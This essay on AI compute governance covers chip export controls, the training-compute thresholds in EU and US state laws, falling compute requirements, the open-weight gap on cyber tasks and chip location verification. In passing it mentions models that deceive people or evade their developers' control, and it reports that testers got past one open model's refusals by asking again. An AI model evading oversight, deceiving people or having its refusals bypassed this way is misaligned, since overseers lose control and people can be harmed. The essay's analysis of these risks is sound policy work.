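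A government looking for frontier training would have little use for such a low trigger. The government would collect information on many Chinese customers far from the frontier, but learn nothing about an Indian or French company that rented 50,000 H100s in Japan and used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for its own use.

A low trigger makes more sense for denying China useful computing power. In five months, 758 H100s could perform the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek-R1 took to train. They could also run finished models, and BIS wanted to prevent both uses. The dangers it listed, including disinformation and the theft of algorithms, were again forms of misuse. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar added another purpose, saying the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

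The rule's text, like that of the earlier controls on China, is consistent with either preventing misuse or keeping a lead. BIS's licence decisions will be better evidence of its aim. If it refuses ordinary commercial customers as readily as military ones, the wish for a lead will explain its decisions better than the fear of misuse.

National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered them by requiring providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Because that proposal has not been finalised, a Chinese company that rents 20,000 H100s in Virginia falls under neither rule, although sanctions and older bans on helping foreign weapons programmes still apply. The same rental in Japan would exceed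 the limit 26 times over.

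## Which risks do the training-compute thresholds in law track?

Training-compute thresholds cover developers that customer checks at cloud providers miss, because the duties fall on whoever trains the model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with such thresholds, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, contained two. The risks named in these five texts overlap heavily, yet the thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, so the numbers must depend on something besides the risks.

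### Who has to do what

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Both thresholds were provisional. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

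Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

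California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

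New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) both shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Illinois act also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

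| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Systemic risk |
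| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Much the same as New York, plus audits | Nearly the same as California |

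### Weapons and loss of control in one definition

The 2023 order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deceiving people. The first two are misuse risks and the third is an accident risk, but developers had the same reporting duties for all three.

The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

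- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Davis Wright Tremaine add that the Illinois law as enacted also lists fraud.

Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is an accident. The middle item could be either, since a criminal might tell an AI agent to attack a bank's network and leave it unsupervised, or the agent might attack without being told to. But the wording leaves out a common kind of misuse. If a gang used a frontier model to plan a cyberattack and supervised every step, the attack would have meaningful human oversight and would not fall under this item, however much damage it did. The 2023 order did not have this gap because it covered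 powerful cyber capabilities regardless of who controlled them.

The states' definition also covers little structural risk. A race that pushes every developer to test less may cause many small failures, none of them large enough to qualify. If one failure causes a catastrophe, the definition covers the catastrophe but not the race that led to it. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful but harmful federal surveillance programme.

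EU legislators wrote a much broader definition. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* quotes it as covering risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, for instance because of the models' reach. The definition also includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. One of the Act's introductory recitals mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control, so the term covers weapons and runaway systems as well as damage to democratic institutions.

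A risk is systemic in the EU's sense if its effects spread widely, whereas a structural risk arises from the incentives and competition around AI. A single careless developer could therefore create a systemic risk even if it had no competitors. The AI Act's duties fall on each developer separately, but because they bind all developers, they may ease the pressure to skip tests. The same is true of SB 53, which makes compulsory the safety frameworks that the leading developers had already published voluntarily, although each developer still writes its own.

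### How to estimate training compute

A developer can count operations from the number of chips and the time they spend working. It can also estimate the total from the design of the model:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

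6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold but a tenth of the states' threshold.

The formula also misses part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model then writes 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from all of them takes six more. This adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 10^26. An estimate based only on the amount of text the developer had collected would be 40% below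 the threshold.

The three state laws count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that the EU total also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A developer that used one large model to write the training data for another might therefore have to count that computation under EU law but not under the state laws.

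### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, compares compute with other possible triggers, including direct estimates of risk, tests of a model's capabilities, and "effective compute". Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so a run that gets four times as much out of each operation counts as four times as large. These measures are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but harder to obtain or agree on.

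A large part of the argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating by capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover these only after training or even after release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI and RAND, adds that others can verify the compute figure afterwards. Because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares universities and small companies without a list of exemptions.

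*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports compute thresholds but calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that they are imprecise because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. It concludes that regulators should not base high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

The five laws mostly follow this advice, since crossing their thresholds leads to reports, tests and safety plans rather than a ban. The argument for a filter gives much less support to the training bans that Dalrymple and MIRI proposed, because a developer whose harmless model was wrongly caught by a ban would lose the model, rather than just losing some time and money to an inspection.

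### The case against, after two years of new models

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If she is right, regulators will examine harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with less compute than the threshold.

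There was already good evidence for the second problem. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise performance by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase would. With a fivefold improvement, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, although the improvement took very little computation. A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and gains similar abilities with much less compute.

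The problem has become worse because a developer can now have a finished model reason at length before answering, or attempt a task many times and choose the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. None of the five laws counts this computation at the time of use towards its threshold. Including it would be hard because the total depends on how someone uses the model and may change from task to task.

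*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the gains from using more computation to run a model often level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. The extra computation also costs money every time the model is used. A government hacking unit could pay for it, as could a developer using its own model to do research, but most petty criminals could not. Running models with more computation therefore weakens the thresholds mainly against state misuse and accidents inside AI companies.

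Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to some laws than to others. The EU can correct errors in both directions, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP and a developer can argue that its model above that threshold is harmless. The state definitions provide for neither. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the fixed number stays in force in the meantime. Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for the states' rules than Hooker's argument might suggest, because developers have to count the compute it uses.

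The state laws also cover few companies that modify someone else's model. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A company could therefore download a published frontier model and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards without becoming a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

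### Choosing models by what they can do

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, instead has officials test models' cyber capabilities on classified benchmarks to decide which are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers of covered models are asked to give the government 30 days to examine a new system before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

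A threshold based on benchmark scores tracks a named risk much more closely than 10^26 FLOP does. It could cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers and would exclude a huge one with no such skill. But a developer cannot know before training how its model will score, and it cannot check the model against benchmarks it is not allowed to see. Participation is also voluntary.

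The test is also narrower, since it measures only cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to AI security in federal policy, and a cyber benchmark is consistent with that shift. It might catch a misaligned system that was good at hacking, but it would not show whether the system was likely to deceive its developer. For accident risk, a crude threshold that covers every very large model may be more useful than a precise test of one ability, because nobody yet knows which abilities will matter most.

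### How many models are above each line?

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra when legislators adopted it, and 10^26 FLOP was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported no known model above 10^26. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number rising faster each year.

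These are median forecasts, and they are hard to check because developers publish so little. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites other researchers who observed that leading developers had become reluctant to share even basic details such as a model's architecture and compute. The state laws do little to change this, because the transparency reports they require must list a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not its training compute. If a company publishes no report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law.

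California's legislators seem to have recognised the difficulty, because they told the Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that people other than the developer can verify. A developer can easily apply a training-compute threshold before training, but outsiders can verify the result only if they can see the chips, the records or the model's design.

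If the forecasts are roughly right, 10^26 FLOP will stop marking the frontier, and the revenue test will increasingly determine who has to follow the heavier rules. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so the Commission would have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold. Raising it would be consistent with the recital, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 would not become less dangerous by 2028 just because better models existed.

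### Where the numbers came from

The main threshold in the 2023 order was set at five times GPT-4's estimated compute, to exclude every model known at the time but give the government notice of the next generation. That is a sensible way to look for unexpected abilities, including ones that could lead to loss of control. But weapons assistance, hacking and deception are unlikely to become dangerous at exactly the same amount of compute, so the threshold probably tracks the frontier rather than any of these three risks.

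The EU's threshold tracks general capability as it stood when the law was written. Under the recital, compute is one of the "relevant approximations" for capability, and regulators should adjust the threshold as technology changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites press reports suggesting that negotiators may have come down from a figure above 10^26. A cut of at least tenfold during negotiations would be hard to explain by new evidence of danger, but it would make sense if negotiators had decided to include the leading models already on sale.

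California's legislators were open about wanting to limit who is regulated. In their findings, they called for alerting the public to risks from the "very most advanced" systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that smaller companies' models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. The $500 million revenue test has even less to do with danger, because a developer's lack of revenue makes neither misuse nor loss of control less likely. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and still have no duty to publish a risk framework.

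New York's original test, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. The earlier estimate of $390 million for such a run assumed $5.60 per chip-hour, so the cost test would exempt nobody training on H100s until the price fell below about $1.40. It would then exempt developers who could pass the compute threshold for $100 million or less.

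New York's original Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. This came closer to tracking risk, since a distilled copy can have much of the original's ability. The amended definition replaced the cost tests with California's revenue test and does not mention distillation. The amendment made the law simpler and matched it to California's, but it also removed one of the few provisions aimed at capable models trained with little compute.

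Illinois appears to have taken its compute threshold from earlier rules. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it mirrors the 2023 order, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of California and New York. With a common threshold, developers don't have to work out three different totals. But the Illinois threshold is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the state's legislators thought dangerous.

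### The biological threshold

The 10^23 threshold in the 2023 order is the one most clearly chosen with misuse in mind. It applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that biological design tools can help researchers, but people could also use them to design new pathogens or toxins. A malicious user might even alter a dangerous sequence just enough to get it past DNA suppliers' screening.

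Such a model is unlikely to escape human control, because it only predicts or designs molecules, and a person would normally have to choose a dangerous one, make it and release it. Someone could cause an accident with a molecule they believed was harmless, but the order's questions to developers specifically covered tests of whether a model lowers the barriers to biological weapons, a danger that depends on who uses the model and for what.

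The low threshold also cannot have been meant to spare small developers. By the formula above, a biology model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. At the same rental price, that much computation would cost about $390,000, which many universities could afford. In 2024 more than 200 models of all kinds exceeded 10^23 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Applying the threshold to every model would therefore have covered many with no special biological ability. The drafters instead kept the threshold low and limited the rule to models trained on a particular type of data.

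Even this threshold was a rough guide to danger. It would have missed the toxin program described earlier, which ran on a laptop, and it would have covered harmless work on crops or enzymes. It also only required developers to file reports, which would not have stopped anyone from misusing a model after its release.

None of the four later laws has an equivalent. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they don't cover a specialised biology model, however much compute its developer used. The EU's threshold also applies only to general-purpose models.

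## Can a rule aimed at the largest training runs also stop misuse?

President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its threshold for models in general. The general threshold was a frontier ceiling, a limit or duty that applies to the largest training runs. The biological threshold was closer to a capability floor, the least compute with which anyone can obtain a given dangerous capability. A training rule can stop someone from building a model with that capability only if its threshold is at or below the capability floor.

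When a leading developer first produces a dangerous capability, the rule's compute threshold may match the compute needed to produce it, but the two soon diverge. Leading developers go on to larger runs, and a regulator who wants to keep watching the frontier has to raise the threshold. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability. Someone who fears unexpected behaviour has good reason to follow the largest runs, but a malicious user can use an older model if it is good enough.

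### Wider access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explained both movements with one model. The price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's training budget buys, and the algorithms determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Because hardware and algorithms both improve over time, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys better performance each year (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had described the same two effects for training data.

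A frontier ceiling covers each new dangerous ability when it appears but stops covering it as the ability spreads. Suppose models become able to break into well-defended networks once their performance passes a certain level. The largest developer trains such a model first. Later a mid-sized company can train one on its ordinary budget, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest developer has much better models, which may have another dangerous ability that nobody else can yet reproduce.

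Pilz and colleagues expected most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models. Because some abilities emerge abruptly, nobody can list in advance which abilities a record-sized training run will produce. Their example was GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding.

The link between size and novelty looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute. Many of the gains came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. If the next surprising capability comes from a new training method, it could appear in a model below the ceiling. The leading developers would probably still see it first, because they have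 the most researchers and the most compute for experiments. But a rule based only on the size of the run might miss it.

### How fast does the floor fall?

Training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Estimates for language models are much less certain.

The compute needed for a given performance is usually said to fall threefold each year, a figure that comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of about 1.8× to 6.3×.

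Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6×. They put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, because they had to estimate it from only 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. Depending on the family, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no fall) to 50.

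The highest of the three rates, 60×, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Unlike the other two, it measures how quickly the compute that later developers need to match a score falls once an earlier model has reached it. For each of a series of scores, the post identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to the decline. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60× a year, but the median is 16×. The post gives a best guess of 20×, with an 80% confidence interval of 2× to 200×.

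Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. Later developers know the result is possible, may know how someone achieved it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such outputs to isolate the relationship between compute and capability. The catch-up rate is more relevant to misuse, since a malicious group would use any help it could get.

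The catch-up estimate is also uncertain. The individual lines in MIRI's full post imply that the compute needed to match a given score falls by anywhere from 2× to 30,000× a year, and one critic in the replies took this spread as proof that the method was unreliable. The critic added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, but still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about thirteenfold in the following year.

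If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(r) months. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the three rates give:

| Yearly fall | Source | What it measures | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Better pre-training, 2012–2023 | 25 months | 75 months |
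| 6× | Ho and colleagues | Better methods among leading models | 15 months | 46 months |
| 60× | MIRI | Matching scores that earlier models had reached, 2023–2025 | 7 months | 20 months |

Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of these runs further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve by about 1.3× a year. If the compute needed also falls threefold each year, a capability that costs $390 million today (the earlier estimate for 10^26 FLOP) would cost about $23 million after 25 months.

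The last column is much less reliable than the one before it, because a rate measured on large runs may not hold for small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured the loss. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had studied, they could explain only a gain of less than 100× at small scale.

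Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they could reconstruct at larger scale came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. They concluded that progress in algorithms has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. If so, the floor may fall quickly for a company with 10,000 chips and slowly for a group with 50. But they experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated a long way. They also left gains from better data out of their totals because the size of those gains was too uncertain, and a small group could benefit greatly from them.

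Epoch AI's newsletter offers a guess of about 10× for the yearly fall once all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At the ends of that interval, a tenfold fall would take about seven months or more than three years. A legislator therefore cannot know how long a threshold will keep a given capability out of reach.

A regulator could try to follow the floor by lowering the threshold every year. Even at the slowest of the three rates in the table, the threshold would have to drop from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP in a little over six years. The rule would then cover a great deal of ordinary commercial and university work, and would lose the main advantage of a frontier ceiling, which is that it exempts nearly everyone.

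### Downloading a model instead of training one

Most malicious users will never train a large model, because they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The capabilities available to these users therefore depend on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The size of the gap depends on the test. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private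 ones. Developers can't train on the private questions, so the public results may make open models look better than they are.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

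The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. They do show that running costs are a minor obstacle. An attempt at a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. A compute provider would not notice a customer spending $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

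The gap between open and closed models may have widened since. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026. Those models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI and its US counterpart then tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped develop attacks without refusing.

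A frontier ceiling can stop this kind of misuse only if it covers the open model's developer and restricts publication of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 was below every general threshold in the laws discussed earlier. Those laws also let a developer above the threshold publish its weights. The developer may have to test the model and report on its risks, but once the weights are public, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

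### Small models with dangerous abilities

Some of the fall in the floor comes from distillation, which depends on frontier models. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

A limit that prevented a very large run would also delay the small models that others could have distilled from it. Reporting duties would not delay them, because the large model would still exist. A closed developer can make distillation harder by restricting who uses its model and how much, but it has to notice the copying first. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical check for developers who use distillation to stay below a threshold.

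Specialised biological models are even harder to reach with such a rule, because they have never needed nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues noted that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of 10^26. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could perform that many operations in about three days, for roughly $400 at the earlier rental price. Even the order's special threshold for biological data was a thousand times too high to cover that model.

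Pilz and colleagues wrote that a model about as small as AlphaFold could help a weapons developer by predicting how viral proteins interact with a host. The user would still need biological training, a laboratory and materials. A general-purpose model could explain each step to a novice, which is one reason to think that large models add a danger of their own. But a specialised model may be enough for a skilled malicious user, and neither chip controls nor training thresholds would have much effect in that case. As with the toxin program that ran on a laptop, controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment are more likely to help.

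### Does early warning leave enough time?

Supporters of frontier rules can accept all this and reply that the rules need not stop misuse directly. If dangerous abilities appear first in a few large models, a government that watches those models will learn of the abilities early and can prepare before they spread. Pilz and colleagues called the time before they spread the "critical period" and wanted governments to use it. Developers would test their models and share what they found, and defenders would use the most advanced models to protect against weaker ones.

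In cybersecurity, there are signs that defenders have used AI to find flaws before attackers had equally good models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities around the time of Claude Mythos Preview, with 21 notable organisations disclosing around 1,500 serious ones. The timing suggests that AI helped find them but doesn't prove that it found them all, and a disclosed flaw remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

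For early warning to work, someone has to discover a dangerous ability while only the leading developers have it. Pilz and colleagues warned that some of these abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. The developer must also tell people who can act on the information, and a reporting duty on the largest runs helps with this. If a spy steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the time to prepare ends immediately.

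Defenders also need enough time to repair their weaknesses before open models catch up. AISI found that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, measured between release dates. Suppose, for illustration, that testers need six weeks after a closed model's release to establish what it can do, and that defenders need another six weeks to get access to it. Defenders would then have between one and four months to find and repair their weaknesses, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. A developer can give defenders more time by testing its model and giving them access before release, provided that no competitor releases an equally capable model first.

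Finally, a defence must be possible. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of customers. Biology may favour the attacker much more, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The leading developers' advantage also shrinks if performance on a task has a natural limit, because better models add little. They can still run many more copies of their models than an attacker, but this helps only where more effort produces a better defence.

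The reply is therefore strongest for hacking, where the relevant models are large and defenders can use them to find flaws first. It is weak for specialised biological models, which may appear without any warning from frontier models. In both cases the frontier rule provides information, and preventing harm depends on how others use it, including how much governments spend on defences.

Accidents also become harder to prevent as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Pilz and colleagues considered a case in which a leading developer trained a model it could not control, recognised the danger and declined to deploy it. Better methods would still let more developers train such a model with less compute, and one of them might be less careful. The leader could not safely use its own model as a defence, and others would catch up while it worked on safety. A limit on the largest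 runs might catch the first uncontrollable system but miss a later one. Pilz and colleagues thought that a long pause might therefore need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and that even this might not fully control the spread of such models.

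## What can be verified about the use of AI chips, and whom would it protect?

Every limit on computing power, from an export ban to a worldwide pause, depends on someone being able to check that others obey it. Hardware verification would provide such checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The four ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) and "speculative". Mechanisms for harder checks are further from use. Inspectors can already find a large data centre, and they could soon check roughly where a chip is, but nobody has built a chip that can prove what training it took part in.

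### Where a chip is

The simplest tool is a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identifier and records its owners from manufacture to disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as near-term. A registry shows only what owners have declared, but inspectors can use it to identify which chips to look for. With a list of serial numbers, for example, an inspector could have asked Megaspeed to show the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites.

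A signal-delay check, also called a ping, tests a location directly. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so a reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure unless it knew the signal had travelled by fibre.

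Real replies take longer because routers and chips take time to process them. But delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the check is good at confirming that a chip is where it should be. If a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore had been moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules that out. The method could not distinguish Shenzhen from neighbouring Hong Kong.

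*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that such checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. Brass and Aarne estimated that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure component that could sign the replies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates the software version as near-term, while a version built into the hardware with strong protection against tampering still needs R&D.

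A successful location check proves that a device holding the chip's key was near a certain server at a certain moment. This establishes the chip's location only if the key has never been extracted from the chip and the server can be trusted. A chip that does not reply may be in China, sitting in a warehouse, or broken. A missing reply is a reason to send an inspector, but without the registry the inspector would not know that a chip was missing.

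In a 2026 report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared signal-delay checks with inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several other ways of locating chips remotely. The criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks currently meet all four. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them.

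That result comes from a model, and nobody has yet used either method against smugglers on a large scale. Feldgoise said that signal-delay checks have serious limitations and that inspections would still be useful for following up leads. He expected the checks to raise smugglers' costs but thought it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

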